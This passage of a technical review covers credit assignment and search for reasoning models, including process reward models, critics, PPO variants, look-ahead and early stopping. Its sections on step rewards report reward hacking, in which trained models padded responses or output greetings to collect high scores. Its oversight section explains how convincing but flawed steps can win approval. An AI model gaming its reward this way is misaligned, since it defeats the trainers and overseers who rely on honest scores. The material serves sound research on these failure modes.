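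One of their examples shows why. A response had three planning steps and six solution steps, several of which the PRM marked as wrong. Each step's credit was the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. The planning steps got credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps got negative credits. The first solution step scored well itself, but the low scores of later steps outweighed its score. Training on this response makes the model more likely to write planning steps and less likely to write solution steps.

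Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. Each step up to the worst one gets the lowest score from that step to the end, and later steps get zero. In the example, every step then has negative credit, and the first wrong step has the lowest. Adding filler steps doesn't help, because an extra step cannot raise the minimum.

Trained with this rule and no known answers, the 7-billion-parameter model did about as well as one trained on right answers. (Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3%, but their five listed scores average 48.3%, the same as for the model trained on right answers.) After about 270 updates, however, the PRM's rewards kept rising while the number of right answers fell sharply. This happened in every run that used only the PRM. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing.

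The PRM gave these responses high scores because it processes text from left to right, so its scores cannot reflect the fact that no solution follows. A greeting is an acceptable start to a solution because it contains no mathematical error, but the response is faulty because it ends without giving a solution.

Checking the model's answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this collapse and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from AMC23, a set of only 40 problems. Checking answers does not always prevent collapse, however. In another run, with the PRM's rewards doubled, the model began to write long, repetitive responses that still passed the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates.

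### How close this comes to Berliner's delaying moves

Planning without solving most closely resembles the horizon effect. As long as a response keeps planning, it postpones the calculations in which the PRM would find errors, much as White's pawn move to e5 postponed the attack on the bishop. Repeating trivial steps is less similar, because it only collects small rewards and does not hide a coming loss.

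The two cases also differ in whether looking further ahead would correct the error. Berliner's program misevaluated the position by its own standard and would have rejected the pawn move after searching one ply further. A model that pads its responses does receive the extra reward, so looking further ahead would not correct it. The error is in the reward itself. A chess program also loses material by delaying, whereas a model trained on summed step scores gains reward for every step of delay.

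### How critics fail in long chains

When only the final answer earns a reward, the critic has to estimate which steps mattered. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured how well it does this in a PPO run on MATH with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model. They sampled 256 rollouts from each prefix and treated the success rate as the true value. The critic improved during training, but at best only about 65% of its estimates were within 0.05 of that value. For most of the run, it was barely better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

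The critic's predictions explained 70–90% of the variation in results, so it looked well trained by a standard measure. But a critic can predict results well by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't compare next steps.

VinePPO drops the critic and estimates each value from nine rollouts. Each update took up to twice as long as PPO's with the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with a smaller one. But the estimates were good enough that it reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time with the larger model and one third with the smaller.

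The critic's errors grew towards the end of the chain. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble text the critic has already seen, while later steps vary more. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, argues that early steps should be the hard ones to judge when only the final result is known. Suppose each step blurs the difference between a good and a bad start, multiplying the remaining information by a factor η below 1. The result's information about a step then shrinks exponentially with the number of steps after it. Emadi's figures fit a simple formula for how many steps back from the end a critic can learn:

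H ≈ ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

Here n is the number of finished chains and Δ² is the strength of the original difference. In an example from semiconductor manufacturing, η is 0.85, Δ² is 0.2 and n is 10,000, which gives 47 steps. Doubling the number of chains adds only about four steps. Reaching 94 steps would take 20 million chains.

How much this limit matters for reasoning depends on η, which may be close to 1. Kazemnejad and colleagues show one response in which a single early step supplied the key idea, and the model always finished correctly after it. The final result carries plenty of information about such a step. If the model usually repairs a bad start, the result carries less information about the start, but the start also matters less. The limit should matter most when many early steps each make a small difference.

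Emadi cites *VinePPO* as evidence that critics give nearly constant predictions for early steps. Its measurements do not directly support this, because they show the largest errors at late steps. The early predictions could still be nearly constant, since a constant prediction has a small error wherever the true values are similar.

### Repairing the critic

A critic can also misjudge early tokens because of how developers initialise it. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied this at ByteDance with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*. Developers often start the critic from a reward model that has learned to score only complete responses. It tends to give early tokens low scores because the response is incomplete, so the value seems to rise as the text gets longer.

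PPO usually estimates a token's advantage by adding up later changes in value:

A(t) = δ(t) + λδ(t+1) + λ²δ(t+2) + …

Each δ is the immediate reward plus the change in the critic's estimate, and λ sets how quickly the weights fall. Suppose the critic's estimate rises by 0.01 per token over 100 tokens, although the chance of success never changes. With λ at 0.95, the first token gets an advantage of about 0.2 and the last gets 0.01, when both should get 0. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in their model, and they blame it for a sharp fall in response length at the start of training. Accuracy also fell.

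Their remedy, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on responses from a fixed policy, before the policy starts to change. The early collapse in response length then disappeared. VC-PPO also uses separate values of λ for the critic and the policy. The critic trains with λ = 1, so it learns to score every prefix directly from the final result. With λ = 0.95, the weight of that result would fall to 0.6% over 100 tokens. The policy trains with λ slightly below 1 to limit noise.

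The table gives accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a context limit of about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO (no critic) | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO, with λ = 1 for the policy | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO, with λ = 0.99 for the policy | 41.9% |

With λ = 1, the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate for the current prefix, and the critic's later estimates cancel out. With λ = 0.99, the later estimates also affect the advantage, and accuracy was 12.5 points higher. This suggests that a well-prepared critic provides useful information along the chain.

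Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, developed the method further with seven additions to PPO. They report better AIME results than GRPO and DAPO, another method without a critic, using the same Qwen model. One addition adjusts the policy's λ to the length L of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

The weights in the advantage fade over roughly 1/(1 − λ) tokens, which here is αL. If α is 0.05, each token's credit depends mainly on the next 5% of the response, however long the response is.

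Shao and Cheng (2025), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, doubt that this solves the problem. They argue that an early step changes the predicted chance of success so little that noise can hide the change. They also expect a neural network to smooth over sharp drops in value, such as the one after a fatal error. Both objections are plausible, but the paper includes no experiments. Their third objection is that a change in the chance of success does not explain why a step was good, but training does not need that explanation as long as the predicted change is accurate.

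### The dispute over step rewards

DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1 lists PRMs among the company's unsuccessful attempts. Cheng and colleagues cite the report when discussing the risk of reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without doing the task. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5 instead learned from rewards for answers that a program could check.

Another objection to step-level training is the number of rollouts it needs, which Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Step-GRPO*, put at more than 20 times the number needed for rewards on final answers. They also point out that a fixed PRM does not adapt as the policy's writing changes. PRIME, described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), addresses both problems by updating its step rewards during training using only final answers. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, the same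 starting model averaged 48.9% after training with PRIME and 48.0% after training on final answers.

The best argument for step rewards is that rewarding only the final answer wastes information about the correct steps in failed responses. *Save the Good Prefix* examined 3,000 failed responses and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the correct part made up 34% of the steps. The model solved 8 of 30 AIME problems only by continuing from the correct part of a failed attempt.

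A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question if all its responses fail, because each reward equals the group's average. *Save the Good Prefix* uses a PRM only to find the first error in a failed response and gives every token before it the same reward, α, between 0 and 1. Suppose all four responses to a question fail, two are correct for the first half, the other two go wrong immediately, and α is 0.5. Averaged over their tokens, the responses earn 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, so the group's average is 0.125. Subtracting this average gives the correct halves an advantage of 0.375 and all the other text −0.125, so training favours the correct beginnings.

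This reward also avoids the padding problem, since α is the same whether the correct part has two steps or twenty. It gives the model no incentive to stop at safe steps either. If a response begins correctly and then attempts the problem with probability p of success, it receives α(1 − p) + p on average, which is never less than the α it would receive for stopping. But the method depends on the PRM finding the first error reliably.

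The researchers, most of them at Tencent, report that their method consistently beat both final-answer rewards and earlier PRM methods in tests with Qwen3 models. This result supports using the PRM for the narrower task that tests such as ProcessBench measure, but it is not evidence for summing step scores.

Li and colleagues also report gains after combining all the step scores into one reward for the response. They object to using the minimum score because it can give too much weight to a detour the model later abandons. Their method raised a small model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 28.7% to 36.7% and cut its average response from about 11,800 tokens to 2,800. The accuracy gain is two or three problems out of 30. The reward also penalises long chains, so the shorter responses may not reflect better judgement of steps.

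*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should judge a PRM by the policy it helps to train. Gao and colleagues' results support this. They used a kind of PRM that helps to select answers, but their model got much worse when they used the PRM's scores directly as rewards.

Companies use different approaches. ByteDance kept the critic, and Yuan and colleagues report using VC-PPO on an internal model. Alibaba combined an outcome reward model with checks of the final answer to train Qwen2.5-Math.

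### Approval before the consequences show

The same problem arises in oversight when a person or a reward model approves each step as a model works, because a step can look good at the time and do harm later. Whether training encourages such steps depends partly on whether later scores can cancel the reward those steps earned.

The flawed step raised the score from 0.5 to 0.9, and the next line lowered it to 0.2. Suppose a sound but less impressive step would have raised the score to 0.6, and the next line to 0.7. The table shows the credit for the first step in each case, before any reward for the final answer.

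| How training assigns credit | Convincing but flawed | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of this score and later ones | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Lowest score from here on | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Sum of this change in score and later ones | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Immediate change in score only | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Gao and colleagues' Delta | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The last two rules give the flawed step a higher reward because they don't count the later drop. A reward for right answers can outweigh this advantage. With Gao and colleagues' weights, a right answer earns 5 and Delta gives the flawed step 0.3 more, so the flawed step has the higher expected reward only if it lowers the chance of a right answer by less than 6 percentage points.

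There may be no program that can check a business plan or a piece of medical advice. The flaw may also show only after the response is complete, when someone acts on it. If the second score in the flawed case had stayed at 0.9, all five rules would have favoured the flawed step. Adding up later scores helps only if scoring continues until the consequences appear.

The models in these experiments produced filler, endless planning and birthday greetings, which a reader would notice at once. A flawed argument that the PRM scores highly and a human reviewer finds convincing would be much harder to detect.

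## Look-ahead, stopping points and uncertainty estimates for reasoning chains

Chess programs reduce horizon errors by searching critical lines further and scoring only quiet positions. Developers of reasoning systems have tried versions of both, and their systems can also replace a bad step. All of these remedies use extra computation, so a fair test compares them with a simpler method that uses the same amount, such as best-of-N with more samples.

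### Looking ahead from each prefix

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* tested *lookahead search*, a modified beam search, in 2024. The system continues each candidate prefix for up to k more steps, always choosing the most likely token. The PRM scores the end of that continuation, and this score replaces the candidate's own. Greenblatt's chess program looked further in a similar way, but only along the line it was about to choose.

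A more thorough version samples several rollouts from each candidate and runs them to the end. Suppose a complete solution has ten steps and 1,000 tokens, so the rollouts average about 500 tokens. If the search keeps 4 prefixes, tries 4 next steps for each, and samples 8 rollouts from every candidate, it generates 4 × 4 × 8 × 500 = 64,000 extra tokens per step. Over ten steps that is 640,000 tokens, enough for 640 independent solutions.

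A system facing a new question also has no known answer to check the rollouts against, so it needs a reward model or some other sign of success, such as agreement between rollouts.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* counts a search with N chains and k steps of look-ahead as N × (k + 1) samples, so 16 chains with three steps of look-ahead use as many samples as 64 chains without it. The researchers tried k = 1 and k = 3 with a PaLM 2 model on MATH problems, using budgets of up to 256 samples. At equal budgets, look-ahead generally did worse than the other methods. They attribute this to the extra samples used for continuations and to the search exploiting the PRM. Some searches produced solutions that ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps. Looking further ahead can't correct a PRM that scores such text too highly, because the same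 PRM scores the end of the continuation.

Their PRM had learned from rollouts, so its scores already estimated how a chain would turn out, and a short continuation could add less information. Look-ahead might help more with a PRM that judges only whether the steps so far are correct, but the experiment did not test that combination. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) cites the poor result as its reason for leaving look-ahead and Monte Carlo tree search out of its comparison.

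Look-ahead has done better in systems that have no PRM. *φ-Decoding* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulates a continuation of each candidate step and measures the average log-probability the language model assigns to it. A candidate scores higher if this average is higher than it was one step earlier, and also if its continuation resembles those of many other candidates. The second criterion guards against wrong steps that the model is sure of. The system skips look-ahead for candidates with unusually low probability, and ends it altogether once 70% of the simulated continuations fall into one cluster.

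The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over six reasoning benchmarks. Predictive Decoding is an earlier look-ahead method.

| Method | Accuracy | Computation, relative to one chain |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of reasoning | 44.9% | 1 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 54.0% | 52 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 53.8% | 134 |
| Predictive Decoding | 57.0% | 51 |
| φ-Decoding | 59.5% | 48 |

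Removing the look-ahead lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points, so the simulated steps did help. Xu and colleagues compared their method with five others, but none was a majority vote over independent solutions or a search guided by a trained PRM. An advantage over tree searches that use similar amounts of compute does not show that look-ahead would beat a majority vote over 48 independent attempts.

### Choosing where to cut the text

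Another remedy leaves the prefix as it is and changes where the system scores it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, use an ordinary outcome reward model but let the language model's uncertainty decide where each segment ends. They measure this uncertainty by the entropy of the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The next-token entropy is about 0.1 if one token has probability 0.98 and another 0.02, and 1.39 if four tokens are equally likely. The language model keeps writing until the entropy reaches a threshold or the segment reaches a length limit, such as 32 tokens.

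The reward model then scores the whole prefix, including the new segment. If the score r reaches a target τ, the system keeps the segment. If not, it keeps the segment with probability exp((r − τ)/β) and otherwise samples a new one. With a target of 1.0, a score of 0.7 and β = 0.5, the chance of keeping the segment is 55%. The target rises as the response grows, because longer prefixes tend to get higher scores.

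In tests on HH-RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, scores at these cuts tracked the complete response's score more closely than scores at fixed-length cuts did. The method also took about 70% less time than earlier ways of guiding text generation with a reward model. It calls the reward model less often because it scores segments instead of tokens, and it generates less text because it rejects poor segments before the response is complete.

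Ending a segment where entropy is high is closer to a singular extension than to a quiescence test. While entropy is low, only one next token is plausible and the segment continues, as a chess program extends a line in which only one move is good. The segment ends where several tokens are plausible, and the choice among them may decide the outcome. For example, a segment can end at "The safe daily dose is" if several numbers are plausible, even though the next token determines whether the advice is harmful.

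For code, Zhang, Qin and colleagues treat each function as a step, because treating each line as one can produce hundreds of steps, most of them meaningless alone. Their system, FunPRM, prompts the language model to divide its program into functions, each with a short description of what it does, and the PRM scores the program after each function. On 131 LiveCodeBench problems, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 77.1% alone, 79.4% when an outcome reward model selected from eight programs and 80.9% when FunPRM did. FunPRM's lead over the outcome reward model was two problems. It selected only among complete programs, so the experiment does not show whether its scores are good enough to discard half-written ones.

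A function is a natural unit to score, but finishing one does not settle whether the program works. FunPRM's instructions have the model write the main function before the helper functions it calls, so whether a good score for the main function is right depends on code that has not been written yet. If the helpers came first, a system could check each one by running it on test inputs before continuing.

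*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) moves the cutoff earlier, using a PRM to reject candidates so that the system does less computation on branches that will fail. An earlier cutoff saves more computation but gives the PRM less text to score.

### Measuring whether a score is about to change

A quiescence test for reasoning would have to check whether the score is likely to change. It could do this directly by generating a few short continuations, scoring them, and comparing the results with the current score. Tan and Watkinson Medina's filter applies a similar test to chess positions.

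If a PRM's score is an accurate value function, the average change should be zero. The value of a prefix is the average value of the prefixes that come next, weighted by how often the policy writes them:

V(z) = Σ π(s | z) V(z + s), summed over the possible next steps s

A large average change therefore means that the score was wrong, either before or after the continuation. The invented scores below show three cases.

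| Prefix | Score now | Scores after four short continuations | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.80 | 0.82, 0.78, 0.81, 0.79 | 0 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.35, 0.25, 0.40, 0.20 | −0.50 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.30, 0.25 | 0 |

C is quiet. D resembles Berliner's bishop position, where a little more play exposed a loss. E is unsettled because its outcome depends on the next step, but 0.60 is the right score if the policy will finish the chain unaided. If the search will keep choosing between steps, E is worth more than 0.60, since the search can keep the continuations that score 0.95 and 0.90.

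With four continuations of 50 tokens for each of 16 candidates, this test uses 3,200 tokens per step, a twentieth of what the full rollouts use. It finds only faults that appear within those 50 tokens and that the PRM can detect. It also needs adjusting if the PRM scores whether the reasoning so far is correct, because those scores should drift down as each new step adds another chance of a mistake.

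*Martingale Foresight Sampling* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) builds a search around the idea of a martingale, a quantity whose expected change is zero. Like φ-Decoding, it simulates continuations and measures their quality by the probability the language model assigns them. It values each candidate step by the average change in that measure and drops chains that score far below the best one. When even the best next step is expected to bring almost no improvement, the search stops looking ahead, runs the surviving chains to completion and picks the answer by majority vote.

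The stopping rule is close to a quiescence test. The rule for choosing steps differs because it selects the largest rise in the model's confidence in its own continuation, whereas in the test above a large change in either direction is a warning. That confidence can also be high after a wrong formula.

Li, He and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods on six benchmarks, with less computation. They also compared correct and incorrect chains on a set of logic questions. The average change in score was −0.46 for correct chains and −1.03 for incorrect ones, with variances of 0.25 and 0.99, so steadier scores went with correct answers. But both averages are negative, which does not fit the paper's description of successful reasoning as a process that tends to rise.

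### A score with an estimate of its own reliability

Testing every prefix is wasteful if most scores are sound. The PRM that Li, Huang and colleagues trained to predict its own reliability, called BetaPRM, can point to the doubtful ones. It outputs two numbers. The first, μ, is the predicted chance that the chain will succeed. The second, κ, is called the concentration and shows how far to trust the first. Together they define a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates from 0 to 1, with standard deviation

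σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

With μ = 0.75, σ is 0.19 when κ is 4 and 0.07 when κ is 40.

In training, BetaPRM learns to give the observed count of successful rollouts a high probability. For μ = 0.75 and eight rollouts, the probabilities are:

| Successful rollouts | κ = 4 | κ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 17% | 28% |
| 2 of 8 | 3.6% | 0.7% |

A high concentration κ lowers the loss when the prediction μ is close to the observed ratio and raises it a lot when μ is far off. An extra penalty further discourages a high κ wherever the two disagree.

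Each prefix has only one count, so BetaPRM has to learn κ from groups of similar prefixes. If half of the prefixes that look alike to the PRM contain a hidden fault and rarely succeed, while the others nearly always succeed, a low κ fits the counts best. BetaPRM can therefore indicate high uncertainty about a kind of text that often contains hidden mistakes, if its training data included enough failures. On an unfamiliar kind of mistake, both numbers could be wrong.

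A prefix can have a high κ while its outcome is still unsettled. If it reliably succeeds half the time, BetaPRM should give it μ = 0.5 and a high κ, even though the next step may decide whether it succeeds.

To use the second number, Li, Huang and colleagues replace fixed best-of-16 selection with a procedure that spends its budget in stages:

1. Sample a few complete solutions and score each by the average of μ − λσ over its steps, which lowers the score where the PRM is unsure.
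2. Calculate a pessimistic and an optimistic score for each solution. Stop if the leader's pessimistic score is higher than every rival's optimistic score.
3. Otherwise, take the rival with the highest optimistic score. Cut it before the first step that looks bad or, if there is none, before the most uncertain step.
4. Write new continuations from the cut, and repeat until the leader is clear or the budget runs out.

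The stopping rule has a precedent in game search, Berliner's B* algorithm of 1979. B* gives each position an optimistic and a pessimistic value and stops once the pessimistic value of one move is at least as good as the optimistic value of every other move.

The researchers trained four versions of BetaPRM from different starting models and tested them on mathematics problems with images. With best-of-16 selection, BetaPRM beat an ordinary PRM by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, and it found faulty steps about as well. The staged procedure, which they tried with two of the versions, cut the number of tokens by 17 to 34% and raised accuracy by a further 0.7 to 2.0 points.

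They also ran the staged procedure with an ordinary PRM and no uncertainty estimate. On the MathVision benchmark, one such version reached 21.4%, compared with 26.0% for BetaPRM. Most of that difference was present without the staged procedure, since the same two PRMs scored 21.4% and 25.7% in plain best-of-16 selection. The procedure's clearer benefit is that it saves tokens.

### Stopping when the answer has settled

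A system can also look for the point where more reasoning no longer helps. Zhang, Gao and colleagues found that step quality peaks and then falls in long chains, and they proposed a rule that uses z-scores, which measure a value's distance from the mean in standard deviations. If recent PRM scores average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a new score of 0.58 has a z-score of −2.4. Because the rule compares each score with others nearby, the peak would appear in the same place even if the PRM scored every step of a problem 0.1 too high. However, a false peak could appear if the PRM loses accuracy late in a chain.

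Other methods decide when to stop by asking the model for its answer partway through its reasoning, without using a PRM. *Early Stopping Chain-of-thoughts in Large Language Models* (Mao, Yin and colleagues, 2025) prompts the model for its current answer after every step, counts how many times in a row it gives the same one, and stops when the answers have converged. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2025) stops when the model is highly confident in a trial answer. On four benchmarks, it shortened DeepSeek models' reasoning chains by 31–43% on average and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Chess programs similarly save time by moving early if the best move has stayed the same as the search deepened.

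These methods come closer to checking that an outcome has settled than either way of cutting the text, but they can still stop too soon. A model adding the numbers from 1 to 20 might give 200 after each of three consecutive steps, then find its mistake when it checks the sum. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* warns that a model can be ready to answer before it has finished exploring or correcting itself. Its method, PUMA, waits until new steps only repeat earlier conclusions and then checks the answer. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* tracks signs of uncertainty in the text and offers a stopping rule with a guaranteed limit on the chance of halting too early, though the guarantee covers only well-posed questions.

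How much a system can save by stopping early depends on when its answers settle. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured the point after which further steps have a negligible or harmful effect on the answer. The paper calls this point the reasoning horizon, which is different from Berliner's use of "horizon". It came at step five of six on grade-school problems and roughly 70–100% of the way through in two logic tasks, so there was little to cut from these short chains. In one model, the later steps interfered with an answer it had already worked out correctly, which may help explain why stopping early can improve accuracy.

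### Going back with an imperfect verifier

Beam search cannot return to a prefix it has deleted. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, propose a method called VGB that can undo its steps. It moves at random through the tree of prefixes, either adding a step or erasing the last one. Let V̂ be the verifier's estimate of a prefix's value. Adding step s to prefix z has weight π(s | z)V̂(z + s), and erasing the last step has weight V̂(z). When the program moves, the chance that it goes back is therefore

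V̂(z) / (V̂(z) + average of V̂ over the next steps)

If the current score is 0.8, VGB has a 50% chance of retreating when the next steps also average 0.8, and an 80% chance when they average 0.2. It therefore responds to the same change in score as the direct test above, and is more likely to retreat when the score turns out to have been too high.

Rohatgi and colleagues show why this matters with a verifier whose scores are always one step late. Suppose a good step should raise the score from 0.5 to 0.8 and a bad one should lower it to 0.2, but the change appears only after the following step. Both steps then score 0.5, and a program that only moves forward has no basis for choosing between them. VGB may also take the bad step, but every step after it scores 0.2, so the chance of going back is 0.5/0.7, or 71%, compared with 38% after the good step. The late score is still enough to correct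 this one-step horizon error.

The main guarantee rests on two assumptions. A program must be able to check complete responses exactly, and the verifier's score for every prefix must be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. For responses of H steps, VGB then needs about

H²(1 + ε)⁴

moves, ignoring logarithmic factors. The complete responses it returns follow almost the same distribution as the correct responses that the language model would write unaided. A run may end on an unfinished prefix, and repeating it until it ends on a complete one brings the total to about H³. The errors in the scores make the process slower, but they do not build up as the responses get longer.

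The second assumption is demanding. Prefix A in the beam search example scored 0.80 with a true value of 0.35, a factor of 2.3, which multiplies the bound by 27. If the true value were 0.01, the factor would be 80 and the bound would be multiplied by about 41 million. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no efficient method can succeed in general if the scores are only known to be within a fixed distance of the true values, such as 0.05. On a hard problem where the best prefixes succeed once in a thousand attempts, an error of 0.05 is large enough to hide the differences between prefixes. Ordinary PRM training reduces the distance between scores and true values but does not limit their ratio.

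A second theorem requires the ratio to be small only on average over the correct responses. It allows many more moves, on the order of H⁵, and gives a weaker guarantee. Typical correct responses keep a reasonable chance of appearing, but some may be much rarer than they should be.

In experiments on completing bracket sequences, VGB balanced accuracy and variety better than methods that pick the best of several blocks of text. It also produced Python tests with a more faithful spread of lengths than a forward-only method did. These gains mostly required extra computation. The tasks were much simpler than writing long mathematical solutions, where a learned verifier is less likely to meet the assumptions.

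### Judging complete solutions

Best-of-N avoids prefix scores by finishing every chain first, but it then needs a good judge. A *generative verifier* is a language model that writes out its own reasoning, for example by redoing a calculation, before it gives a score. This is closer to search than to static evaluation, because the verifier can work something out instead of recognising it in one pass. The high score of o1-mini on ProcessBench suggests that this helps in finding errors. However, a critique of 1,000 tokens for each of 16 candidates adds 16,000 tokens, and a search that included these critiques at every step would add that many each time. Hariri and colleagues add that language models used as judges can favour longer answers or answers in a particular position.

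Exact checks are better where they exist. A computer can run a program on tests or verify a formal proof line by line. But a test suite may pass some wrong programs, and sampling more programs gives it more chances to do so. If one program in 1,000 is right, and the tests pass all of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones, about ten wrong programs pass for every right one.

Even a perfect check of finished chains can't help if none of them is correct. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps, and each step the model generates has a 50% chance of being usable. Then only about one complete chain in a million is correct. If a reliable score could reject each bad step immediately, the model would need about two attempts per step, or 40 in all. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the gap between checking only finished chains and checking every step can grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

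Real scores are less reliable, but they can still save a lot of computation. Finishing 64 chains of 20,000 tokens each takes 1.28 million tokens. Dropping three quarters of them after 2,000 tokens reduces the total to 416,000. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model using extra computation guided by a PRM roughly matched a 32-billion-parameter one on three sets of mathematics problems. That comparison does not separate the benefit of the prefix scores from that of making more attempts.

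*Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) gives more direct evidence. A language model stores intermediate results for every token of every unfinished chain, and when these fill the processor's memory, some chains have to wait. The paper's system, STEP, scores unfinished chains from the language model's internal activations and deletes the least promising one whenever memory is nearly full. It cut the average waiting time for an answer by 45–70% and raised accuracy by 0.4–7.5 points, compared with finishing all the chains and taking a majority vote.
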